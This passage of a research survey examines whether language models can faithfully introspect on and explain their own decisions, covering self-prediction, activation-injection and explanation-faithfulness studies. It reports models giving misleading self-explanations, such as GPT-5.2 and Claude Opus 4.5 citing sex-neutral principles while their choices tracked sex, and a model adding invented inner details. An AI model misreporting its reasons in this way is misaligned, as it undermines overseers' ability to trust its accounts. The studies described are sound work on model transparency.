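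In the second task, the researchers changed some of Qwen3-8B's activations, the numbers inside the model. For example, they replaced some activations for "Paris is the capital of" with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the next word would change, and to what. After training on such cases, Qwen3-8B was exactly right about itself 64.0 percent of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B was right about Qwen3-8B 54.1 percent of the time.

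The third task comes closest to explaining a decision. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A", and an explainer model had to predict whether and how Qwen3-8B's answer would change without the hint. Qwen3-8B's predictions about itself were exactly right 83.4 percent of the time, compared with 58.1 percent for Llama-3.1-8B's predictions about Qwen3-8B. Before training, Qwen3-8B was right only 8.9 percent of the time, so without training it did not use whatever advantage it has.

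The model in Li and colleagues' study explains "itself" only in a loose sense. They kept the model under study fixed and trained a copy of it to do the explaining. The trained copy no longer behaves exactly like the original, so strictly speaking it describes the model as it was before this training.

### Self-knowledge or family resemblance

Li and colleagues take their results as evidence of privileged access. But on the features of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closely related models did about as well as the model itself. All the explainers received the same patterns from inside the network, so none had information that the others lacked, but they differed in how well they could read it. For example, a model has to learn a translation to recognise Llama-3.1-8B's pattern for "city names", unless it already represents cities with nearly the same numbers.

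The larger Llama's results support this reading. After Li and colleagues trained a translation step that brought its activations closer to the target's, its score on whole activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8. More generally, they found that explainers did better when their activations resembled those of the model they were explaining. This is a good practical reason to let a model interpret itself. Developers of such explainers typically start from a copy of the model they want to explain, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models.

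*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes a middle position on the earlier experiments by Binder's and Song's groups. On its interpretation, models predict themselves better than they predict others because each has privileged access to its learned abstractions, but none of the experiments shows that a model is explicitly aware of how it processes a question.

If resembling a model is enough to explain its decisions, a hospital could use an earlier version of its model to explain a diagnosis, and the model's own explanation would deserve no extra weight. Both explanations would also tend to be wrong where the model behaves differently from similar models, for instance because the hospital has fine-tuned it on unusual patients.

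The hint task compared the model with only one outsider, which was not a closely related model. A later experiment helps fill this gap. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether removing a cue would change its answer. All the correct answers in the training data came from the original Qwen3-8B. Training slightly altered the model's behaviour, so on some new questions the correct prediction for the trained model differed from the one for the original.

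On those questions, the trained model's explanations fitted its own current behaviour 79 percent of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82 percent for moral judgements of Reddit users, and 63 percent for refusals of requests that might be harmful. General resemblance does not explain why the explanations favoured the newer behaviour, because the original model is about as similar to the trained model as another model can be. The training data also did not describe how the model's behaviour would change. The researchers checked that the new behaviour wasn't just easier for any outsider to predict.

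The effect appeared only when the training also kept the model's ordinary behaviour close to the original model's. Without this restraint, behaviour drifted further and the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. Nevertheless, Guo and colleagues provide the best evidence so far that a model's reports can match its own behaviour where a related model behaves differently.

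### Predicting a choice without explaining it

Suppose the doctor asks the model, "If I showed you this man's record, would you say he has heart disease?" The network can process the record as usual, arrive at NO and report that it would say NO. This prediction is correct and comes from the computation that would produce the diagnosis. But it doesn't mention blood pressure or chest pain, and the network need not have represented any reason for its NO. Similarly, a shopper might correctly predict that she would take the right-most stockings without knowing that their position affected her choice.

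An explanation has to say what made a difference. If s is the patient's record and sᵢ is the same record with entry i changed, the effect of that entry on the answer is:

effect of entry i = π(NO | s) − π(NO | sᵢ)

Suppose the model answers NO with a probability of 0.8. High cholesterol in the record would lower that probability by 0.05, to 0.75, and high blood pressure would lower it by 0.5, to 0.3. The model needs only the 0.8 to predict its own answer, but to explain the answer it has to indicate that blood pressure had a much larger effect than cholesterol. The run that produced the NO never had to compute what would happen with a different blood pressure.

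Self-simulation could close this gap if the doctor names the change. If the doctor asks whether high blood pressure would alter the answer, the network could work out its answers to both versions of the record and compare them. But this would hardly count as introspection by the criterion of Song, Lederman and colleagues, because the doctor can run the altered record with about the same amount of computation. The exception is a model that reasons at length before it answers, since predicting the answer immediately would take much less computation than running the record. A model would save the doctor far more work if it could pick the decisive entry out of the twelve without the doctor naming it first.

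Direct evidence about reasons is limited and inconsistent. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an earlier experiment in which models did only marginally better than chance at predicting which of two equally applicable rules they would use to make a decision. Binder and colleagues asked models to predict whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway their answers, and the models did no better than an outsider (74.5 against 76.5 percent). The same two models had shown a clear advantage in predicting their answers. By contrast, Li and colleagues found that models' advantage in predicting themselves was largest on hints. Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations are more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations written by other models.

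Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this on behaviour that nobody had planted. Their software looks for surprising responses to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the software renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently caused the error.

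They then ran the self-versus-other test on claims of this kind, such as the claim that renaming the parameters would change the response. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were each trained on 23,944 claims about itself and the same number about the other model. On well over a thousand new claims about each model, the other model did as well as the model itself.

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from that of Li and colleagues, who used nearly the same pair of models. Privileged access may be a fragile effect. Alternatively, both models may still have been learning the general habits of the model they had to predict, so that any private information had not yet affected their predictions. Learning those habits takes longer with varied behaviour than with one kind of hint.

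Answer length may also matter. In the hint task that Qwen3-8B did well on, the answer was a single letter, which a network can compute internally before it reports. Most of the responses that Karvonen and colleagues collected were longer texts. Guo and colleagues found their weakest effect for refusals, which they had to judge from whole responses. This pattern fits the idea that models predict their own behaviour by simulating it. That idea remains a conjecture, because it doesn't fit as well with the hints that Binder and colleagues tried without success.

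### The result that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would combine features from these studies. Researchers would train a diagnostic model and a twin that differs only in its random starting point. They would then fine-tune the model, but not the twin, on many choices that reflect unusual and varied priorities, without describing those priorities in words. For example, the model might learn to give great weight to a flat segment of the heartbeat trace in younger patients but very little in older ones. The twin would receive a full record of the model's new choices, and both would get the same training in how to explain decisions.

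The researchers then show both of them a new patient and the model's diagnosis and ask, in a single run and without suggesting candidates, which entry decided the diagnosis. They find the right answer by changing each entry in turn and running the model many times. The cases that matter are those in which medical common sense and the twin's own habits both point to the wrong entry.

If the twin identifies the decisive entry as often as the model does, the model has no privileged access to its reasons that would be useful to a doctor. If the model does clearly better than the twin, and also better than every other method that takes an outsider no more effort than asking one question, then it has information about its reasons that cannot be inferred from its behaviour alone.

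## Whether a report comes from the process that made the decision

When a model correctly reports that blood pressure was the deciding factor in its diagnosis, it may have guessed this from the patient's record or repeated a stored fact about itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The model says this because it was trained to, not because it has inspected its own design.

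A grounded report would have been different if the flat segment had determined the diagnosis instead, but nobody can tell from a report's wording whether it would have changed. Researchers therefore change a model's activations to see whether its report changes too, or look for parts of the network that both the decision and the report rely on.

### A rule that prints a true message

Introspection in the strict sense of Singh and colleagues requires privileged access and *second-order computation*. Privileged access here means that the input alone would not be enough to produce the report. Second-order computation means that the report comes from a representation about another representation.

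They use an imaginary rule to show that a report can be accurate without meeting the second condition. The activations at any point in a network have an overall size, called the norm, which tampering may increase. A rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the norm passes some threshold. The message would usually be true and would depend on the network's internal state. But the rule only reacts to a large number, and nothing in it represents tampering.

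To tell such a rule from real monitoring, researchers could look at cases where the norm is high without tampering, or normal despite tampering. They could also check whether the rest of the network uses the signal, for example to make answers more cautious. Singh and colleagues offer no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

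A report can be useful to a doctor without meeting the second condition. If a simple rule printed "blood pressure tipped the answer" in exactly the cases where blood pressure did tip it, the message would be worth reading. The threshold rule is still a useful warning, because a report that depends on a stand-in for the real cause becomes false when the stand-in no longer matches the cause.

### Labels that the input gives away

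Singh and colleagues re-examined two earlier studies in which models seemed to read their own activations. In one, Ji-An and colleagues showed a model sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each with one of two labels computed from the model's activations for that sentence. After enough examples, the model could predict the labels of new sentences.

Some of the labels came from a classifier, a small program trained to tell from the model's activations whether a sentence described something unethical. A model could therefore predict these labels by judging the sentences, without any information about its activations. To rule this out, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical judgements before training the classifier, so that the labels still depended on the activations but no longer on whether the sentence described something unethical. The models' accuracy fell almost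 to the level of always giving the more common label.

Other labels came from the main directions in which the activations varied. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers to predict these labels using only the numbers that represent each word before the network processes it. The classifiers did at least as well as the models.

In the second study, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked models to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly they held a belief when the prompt contradicted it. For example, the belief might be that Paris is the capital of France, and the prompt might give Rome instead. For Llama 3 70B, a classifier that received only the names "France" and "Rome" was right 50 percent of the time, and the model itself was right 46 percent of the time. For Gemma 3 27B, the classifier was right 57 percent of the time and the model 48 percent.

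These classifiers show that the models could have succeeded without privileged access, but not that they did. The shuffled labels are stronger evidence against privileged access, because the models failed once the shortcut was gone. But a network may not use an arbitrary direction in its activations for anything, so being unable to report on one doesn't rule out access to the information that determines a diagnosis.

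A test of explanations can have the same flaw. If blood pressure determines the decision in most cases, a model can score well by always naming it. Plunkett and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their fictional shoppers random preferences.

### Planting a concept

Changing the activations but not the text also removes the shortcut. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their networks. On some trials he then added the pattern for a concept, such as bread, to the activations. A model succeeded if it reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

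Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no. Its reports therefore depended on something inside the network that could not be inferred from the text. But it also added details that the experiment could not confirm and that it may have invented, such as that a thought felt "overly intense".

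Singh and colleagues object that a model could succeed by noticing that something is unusual, without detecting that someone has changed its activations. In Lindsey's experiment, something was unusual on exactly the trials where the activations had been changed. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials that left the activations unchanged but used an odd prompt, which told the model that it was obsessed with some concept.

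Four of the five open models tested often mistook the odd prompt for an injection. Gemma 3 27B, for example, reported an injected thought on 48.5 percent of the trials with an odd prompt, but on only 10.9 percent of those with a real injection. The fifth model, Qwen2.5 72B, hardly ever reported an injection. These mistakes matter most for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had otherwise reproduced the pattern found in Claude.

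The models still failed when they could choose "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B classified real injections as injections 40.2 percent of the time and as prompt manipulation 37.6 percent of the time.

### That something is wrong, but not what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9 percent of its coherent answers but named the right concept in 13.9 percent. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 percent were "apple".

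Lederman and Mahowald found no relation between the model's wrong guesses and the injected concept, although the two should have been related if the model had some access to the concept. Qwen also took longer to give a right answer than a wrong one. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its reply, it detected injections about as often as before, but at many layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. They conclude that the models detect a disturbance without identifying its content, and that they name the right concept when the continuing injection pushes the word into their reply.

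Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of human introspection, in which people fill in reasons after the fact. Their control questions also give reason for caution. At one setting, injections led Qwen to claim in 29 percent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree in 16.3 percent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported injections into itself more often than that, so the effect did not disappear when compared with these controls.

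*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also separates detecting a concept from naming it, using evidence from inside the network. In Gemma 3 27B, it traces detection to features that respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress other features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Naming the concept relies mostly on different, later layers.

The same paper found that suppressing the model's learned tendency to refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. Training that teaches models to deny having inner states may therefore hide an ability they have.

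Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, asked models for a more specific report. They disturbed the activations at one of ten labelled words, or at none, and asked the model which word, if any, was affected. On concepts chosen because the models located them well, three models averaged 44 to 66 percent correct, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the ten words.

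The researchers traced the answers to two sets of attention heads, the units that bring in information from earlier words. One set, in the middle layers, influenced whether the model reported a disturbance. The other, one or two heads in a later layer, helped select the place it named. When the researchers pointed these later heads at a different word, that word became the most common answer.

In reply to Singh and colleagues, Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly is a form of introspective access if the model's report depends on the internal change and the model has not inferred that change from its own text. That seems right for a grounded report, which doesn't have to distinguish tampering from other anomalies. But a doctor who asks about a diagnosis wants to know which factor mattered, and the models are worst at reporting the content of the change.

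### Information that never reaches the answer

A network may contain the information a report needs without that information appearing in the report. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3 32B, an open model with published versions from throughout its training. While the model read nine numbered sentences, the researchers disturbed its activations for one of them, then asked it which one. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to identify the sentence from the model's activations just before it answered. Guessing would be right 11.1 percent of the time.

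| Version of the model | Layer of the disturbance | Classifier | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens of training | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Early in training, the classifier was almost always right, while the model did no better than chance. By the end, the model was nearly as accurate as the classifier, at least for disturbances in layer 0. The classifier had somewhat of an advantage because it learned from hundreds of labelled examples, while the model received none.

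Before any training, the classifier was right 37.2 percent of the time, so a disturbance evidently leaves a trace even in an untrained network of this design. Rubin and colleagues infer that a model may locate a disturbance by detecting an obvious trace, without any broader ability to inspect its computation.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found a wider gap in eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters. Given one run with altered activations and one without, a model that can detect the change should usually give the altered run the higher score. The models did so 50.07 percent of the time, which is chance level. A classifier reading the activations of two of these models identified whether they had been altered with 95.8 percent accuracy in one model and 75 percent in the other.

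A model that Ferrara fine-tuned to report changes to its activations correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, so training can teach a model to report this information. Qwen2.5-7B's reports contained some of it even without such training. Its yes-or-no answer never varied, but it stated lower confidence when its activations had changed.

Even a report that responds to the right internal state may respond more to another one. *Don't Ask* (2026) reports that changing a model's activations along the direction for an emotion shifts the model's rating of its own state as expected. Yet the rating is often more closely associated with the representation of a different concept than with the representation of the concept in the question. Similarly, a model's statement that blood pressure mattered might track the patient's age instead, because the two tend to rise together.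 The statement would then be right for most patients but wrong for a young man with high blood pressure.

### From disturbances to diagnoses

The injection experiments are evidence against the claim that a model's reports can never reflect its internal states, but they are much weaker evidence that a model can explain a diagnosis. When a model processes an ordinary record, nobody has altered its internal states, so a mechanism that responds to anomalies has nothing to respond to. The network represents the blood pressure, the cholesterol and the flat segment in the usual way, and the doctor wants to know how much each one contributed to the diagnosis.

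The failures don't directly apply to explanations of decisions either. Training hasn't required models to describe patterns that a researcher adds to their activations, but their training texts include many examples of people giving reasons for decisions. Lederman and Mahowald limit their conclusion to injections and say that models may use other mechanisms to report their preferences. Rubin and colleagues also say that their findings do not rule out introspection.

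A more relevant test needs a real decision, made for reasons the researchers know, and a way to tell whether the report and the decision share a cause. Atkinson and colleagues built such a test from the shopping choices of the fictional characters in Plunkett and colleagues' work.

### Preferences that move to earlier layers

Atkinson and colleagues compared the early version of Qwen3-32B, which reported its preferences poorly (a correlation of 0.25), with the later one, which reported them well (0.83). The two versions chose almost equally well, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.92 between their choices and the intended preferences. No training example had asked for a report. Changes inside the network between the two versions could therefore explain how the model became able to report its preferences.

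The researchers had left the original network unchanged and trained an *adapter*, a small set of added numbers in every layer, so everything the model had learned about the characters was in the adapter. They removed it layer by layer, once from the bottom of the network and once from the top, and noted the layer at which the choices and reports stopped matching the intended preferences. In the version that reported well, this happened five to six layers earlier. The preferences had moved towards the start of the network, where later layers could still use them to produce a report.

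That could have been a side effect of longer training, so Atkinson and colleagues also controlled where a model stored its preferences. They used Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer model that had failed to report accurately when they trained every layer. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate and its choices remained good. When they trained only later layers, its reports were unrelated to its choices or tended to contradict them. The number of trained layers therefore can't explain the improvement.

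This is the study's best evidence that location matters, because the researchers changed the location themselves. It also suggests that developers could make a model better at explaining itself by choosing which layers to train. But Atkinson and colleagues do not know why the larger model's preferences moved to earlier layers without such restrictions.

Written reasoning may get around the problem. When the researchers let Qwen3-32B reason before it reported, even early versions did comparatively well. This was a single run, and they did not establish why. Perhaps a model can write down something it computed in a late layer and then process it again from the first layer. It might also work out what it would choose in a few cases and infer its preferences from those, as an observer would.

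### Comparing the choice with the report

Atkinson and colleagues then asked whether they could recognise a model that reports well without reading its reports. They built 32 pairs of models. In each pair, both models learned the same new character's preferences from the same choices, but one started from the version of Qwen3-32B that reported poorly and the other from the version that reported well. They kept only pairs in which both models chose well, but the correlation between reported and used preferences was below 0.3 in one and above 0.9 in the other.

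They used a method called *attribution patching*, which works like this:

1. While a model makes choices, the researchers turn its new adapter up in steps from zero to full strength. From the effect on the answers, they estimate how much each part of the adapter contributes. The result is a long list of numbers, c.
2. They do the same while the model reports its preferences, which gives a second list, r.
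3. They compare the two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions and 0 if the lists are unrelated:

similarity = (c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + …) / (√(c₁² + c₂² + …) × √(r₁² + r₂² + …))

Suppose an adapter has only three parts, which contribute 3, 1 and 1 to the reports. If they contribute 4, 1 and 0 to the choices, the similarity is 0.95. If they instead contribute 0, 1 and 4, the similarity is 0.37, because the part that matters most for the choices matters little for the reports.

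The similarity averaged 0.34 in the models that reported well and 0.08 in the others. Because these scores are based on estimated contributions, the researchers also checked them by intervention. They kept only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest, and tested the model on the other task. The models that reported poorly needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as those that reported well to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. In the models that reported well, much of what produced the choices evidently also helped produce the reports.

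This comes closer to demonstrating a grounded report than any of the injection experiments, because the report is about preferences that the model acts on. However, all the good reporters started from one version of Qwen3-32B and all the poor ones from the other, so the difference in similarity might reflect something else that changed between versions.

A further analysis avoids this problem by looking only at the version that reported poorly on average. That model was more accurate for some of its 100 characters than for others. If similarity is a sign of grounding, it should be higher for the characters whose preferences the model reported more accurately. It was, but the correlation was only 0.197, so similarity accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in accuracy. Atkinson and colleagues call this "a sign of life rather than a standalone finding".

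### Testing the factors an explanation names

Atkinson and colleagues' method compares two tasks as a whole and does not check any particular reason. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroFaith*, start from the explanation itself. They use another language model to pick out the concepts that the explanation names, then look inside the network to see whether each concept played a part in the answer. The explanation's score is:

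faithfulness = named concepts that pass the test / all named concepts

One set of questions requires two steps. For example, to name the home country of the director of the film *Persona*, a model should first identify Ingmar Bergman and then Sweden. If the model's explanation names Bergman, Bhan and colleagues check whether a method that translates activations into words also finds Bergman in the network. When the models answered correctly, 68.8 percent of Gemma 2 27B's explanations passed this check, compared with 48.4 percent for the smallest Gemma 2 model.

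An explanation that fails this test may still be correct, since the translation method can miss a concept. Or the model may have associated *Persona* directly with Sweden and added Bergman only when explaining its answer, much as Claude added the carried one when explaining its sum. Passing the test doesn't prove that the model used a concept, because the concept can be present in the network without affecting the answer.

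Bhan and colleagues therefore directly tested how concepts influence a model's classification of news articles and legal texts. They found the direction in the activations that corresponds to a concept, subtracted more and more of it, and measured the effect on the probability of the model's answer. Among correct answers about news, the average score was 96 percent for Gemma 2 9B but only 74 percent for the larger 27B model. On legal texts, Mistral 7B scored 94.8 percent and Gemma 2 27B scored 53 percent. A developer could not have predicted these scores from model size and would have to run the test for each model and task.

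Suppose the explanation for the heart patient lists the type of pain, the blood pressure and the cholesterol. Removing the type of pain from the activations lowers the probability of NO from 0.8 to 0.5, and removing blood pressure lowers it to 0.6. Removing cholesterol has no effect, so the explanation scores two out of three and the doctor learns that cholesterol should not have been listed.

The senior colleague's remark is not on the list, so nobody tests it. If the model had named only the pain and the blood pressure, its explanation would have scored 100 percent, even if the remark had influenced the NO more than either of them. This kind of test can detect reasons a model made up, but not reasons it left out.

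An explanation can get a perfect score for accuracy without being grounded, since the model may have learned the right factor from a textbook. NeuroFaith tests whether the named factor influenced the answer, and attribution patching tests whether the answer and the report rely on the same parts of the network. Showing that an explanation is both accurate and grounded requires both kinds of evidence.

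### One explanation or a type of model

A doctor would most like assurance that the explanation on the screen reflects how the model made its decision. NeuroFaith scores single explanations, but each score depends on another model's interpretation of the text and, for classification, also on a prepared list of concepts with labelled examples of each. Bhan and colleagues also trained a faster detector that identifies unfaithful explanations from the activations alone. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100 percent, was between 61 and 75 percent. That is too low to rely on for a diagnosis, and they warn against basing high-stakes decisions on a single measure.

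Attribution patching is even less suited to single cases. Atkinson and colleagues averaged each list of contributions over 50 prompts, so the similarity describes how a model handles a task, not how it produced a particular answer. The similarity also doesn't reliably classify individual models as good or poor reporters. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.26 among the good reporters and 0.10 among the poor ones. If the scores in both groups followed a bell curve, a cut-off at 0.18 would wrongly reject about 27 percent of the good reporters and accept about 16 percent of the poor ones.

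The researchers consider high similarity good evidence that a model reports faithfully, but low similarity only weak evidence that it doesn't. A model with accurate reports and low similarity might be what they call a "correct confabulator", which describes its own preferences correctly without drawing on the process that made the decision.

A certificate for a type of model is more realistic. A developer might establish that a diagnostic model's reports about blood pressure usually share a cause with its diagnoses, and a hospital could then give those reports more weight. The certificate would cover only the version and the kind of question the developer tested. Two versions of Qwen3-32B from the same training run differed greatly in how well they reported, so each new round of training would require a new test.

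If a hospital can look inside the model, it may not need the model's account. If the hospital removes the concept of blood pressure from the model and the answer changes, the model's statement that blood pressure mattered adds no evidence. Ferrara reaches a similar conclusion about supervising AI systems. In the models tested, the activations contained the information that the models' answers lacked.

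But these methods can only test for factors that someone already suspects. NeuroFaith takes the concepts it tests from an explanation, and without one a hospital would have to test every factor it could think of. Inspection also requires access to the network, which most users of commercial models lack, and more time than a doctor has for each patient. It would be sensible for the developer to test a large sample of explanations by inspecting the network, and for doctors to trust the rest as much as the results justify.

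That arrangement works for reasons like blood pressure, which the developer can list in advance. It works less well for influences that nobody has thought of, such as the colleague's remark, because the developer can't include them in the sample. The doctor would have to assume that a model that reports accurately on the listed factors is also accurate about the others. The hotel recommendations, which hardly ever mentioned the order of the list, give some reason to doubt this.

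## How far self-explanations predict behaviour, and whether training improves them

A hospital can also test a model's explanations without looking inside the network. If the type of chest pain was the main reason for a NO, a reader who knows this should be better at guessing the model's answer for a patient with a different type of pain. Researchers can measure that improvement, and they can reward a model for explanations that match its behaviour.

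### Two ways to score explanations

Mayne and colleagues score explanations by their *normalized simulatability gain*. An observer sees a question, the model's answer and a counterfactual, and predicts how the model will answer the counterfactual. The observer predicts once without the model's explanation and once with it. The score is the improvement in accuracy divided by the largest improvement that was possible:

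gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the observer gets 70 of 100 predictions right without explanations and 79 with them. The explanations removed 9 of the 30 mistakes, so the gain is 0.30. An improvement from 90 to 93 gives the same gain, because it removes 3 of 10 mistakes. A gain of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative gain means they made the predictions worse.

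Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use a measure called *Phi-CCT*, which concerns a single factor that the researchers add to the prompt. They record whether the factor changed the model's decision and whether the explanation mentions it, then compute the correlation between the two over many cases. For the senior colleague's remark in the heart case, 100 patients might give these counts:

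| | Explanation mentions the remark | Explanation omits the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Remark changed the answer | 30 | 10 |
| Remark made no difference | 10 | 50 |

The correlation multiplies the two kinds of agreement, subtracts the product of the two kinds of disagreement, and divides by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

Phi-CCT = (30 × 50 − 10 × 10) / √(40 × 60 × 40 × 60) = 1,400 / 2,400 ≈ 0.58

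A hint test like the one Chen and colleagues ran uses only the top row, where this model mentions the remark 75 percent of the time. A model could raise that figure to 100 percent by mentioning every remark it reads. This would not raise its phi-CCT score, because the model would also mention all the remarks that made no difference.

### Predicting 18 models

Mayne and colleagues took their 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Three were medical, three covered employees, incomes and bank customers, and one contained dilemmas for self-driving cars. Except in the dilemmas, each counterfactual was a real record that differed from the original in at most two entries. Earlier researchers had often created counterfactuals by editing records, which can produce impossible patients, such as a woman in her thirties who went through the menopause after 40.

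Five language models acted as observers. The table shows their average accuracy for some of the 18 models, and how often all five predicted wrongly after reading the explanation.

| Model explained | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All five observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
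| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Every model's explanations helped predict its behaviour on average, with gains from 11 to 37 percent. The smallest models had the least useful explanations, but beyond a modest size, larger models' explanations were not consistently more useful. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, had the highest gain. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to reason for longer made little difference.

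Mayne and colleagues also compared the Qwen 3 models' explanations with their reasoning traces. The explanations were more useful for predicting the models' behaviour, even though the traces were more than five times as long. A trace may contain the decisive factor among hundreds of words about other things, whereas a model explaining itself is asked specifically what mattered.

No explanation could have brought the gain to 100 percent, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. An observer who always knew the more likely answer would have reached a gain of 77.8 percent for Qwen3-32B and 91 percent for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were about 35 percent for both, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

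The result also depends on the observer. The three weaker observers improved by 11 to 12 percentage points and the two stronger ones by about 5. The weaker observers' normalized gains (improvement divided by the room for improvement) were still larger, at 33 to 36 percent compared with about 23 percent for the stronger ones.

Part of the benefit came from the weaker observers predicting fewer changes that didn't happen. When the model's answer stayed the same, they wrongly expected it to change 30 to 39 percent of the time without explanations, and 15 to 20 percent of the time with them. Explanations might reduce this error by revealing which factors matter, or merely by making the original answer seem well supported.

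People may benefit much less than these observers did. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to variations on yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy was 61.4 percent without explanations and 63.4 percent with them, a normalized gain of about 5 percent. The difference is about 15 correct predictions out of 700 and may be due to chance. Yet their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. When language models made the predictions in a larger set of tests, explanations raised their accuracy by 15 to 32 percentage points on average, depending on the observer and the type of explanation.

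The volunteers' comments suggest why their results were mixed. They did well when an explanation included a rule that also covered the new question, but a persuasive detail could mislead them. For example, after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

### A principle that changed with the sexes

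Mayne and colleagues give an example of a misleading explanation. A self-driving car's brakes have failed. If it continues straight, it will hit a barrier and kill the four men inside. If it swerves, it will kill four women crossing on a red light. The men and women have the same occupations.

GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight. It explained that both options would kill four people and that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving into people. Neither reason depends on the sex of the people killed. But when the researchers swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill four women and swerving would kill four men, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

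All five observers predicted the opposite, as anyone who believed the explanation would have. GPT-5.2 spared the women both times. One reversal could be chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 also appealed to a principle of inaction and then reversed its choice in the same way.

Cases in which all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation made up 5 to 15 percent of the total, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues call these cases "highly misleading". The label is too strong for some of them, because the count includes cases that the observers would have got wrong without any explanation and cases in which the model happened to give an unusual answer.

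Mayne and colleagues found that misleading explanations were 1.83 times as common when two breast cancer records differed in whether the patient had received radiation therapy. In the income data, differences in education and occupation raised the rate, but differences in race, sex and age did not. They infer that models mostly struggle to describe how they use relevant factors, and are not trying to hide social bias.

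That is only partly reassuring. If race rarely changes a model's answer, an explanation that omits it is usually right, so the average could look normal even if the model never mentioned race in the few cases where it mattered, as in Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts on the two executives.

The gain also varied with the subject, averaging 42.8 percent across all models for diabetes but only 6 percent for the car dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30.4 percent, so an observer would have predicted its choices better without its explanations.

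### The same answer, explained by another model

An explanation can help an observer predict a model's behaviour without containing any self-knowledge, for example if it consists of medical facts that most models share. To control for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer, and used only observers from other families.

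In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman in her thirties, new to her company and on a low salary, would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on her having been there for less than three years. Claude's focused on the salary and entry-level job being poor for someone of her age with a degree. In the counterfactual, she had a postgraduate degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted she would stay, while Claude still predicted she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

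On average, the swap made much less difference. The table shows normalized gains for the three best models in each family. The last column gives the gain from the outsider's explanation divided by the gain from the model's own.

| Family | Model's own explanation | Outsider's explanation | Lead in percentage points | Share of the gain an outsider provides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 | 91% |
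| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 | 92% |

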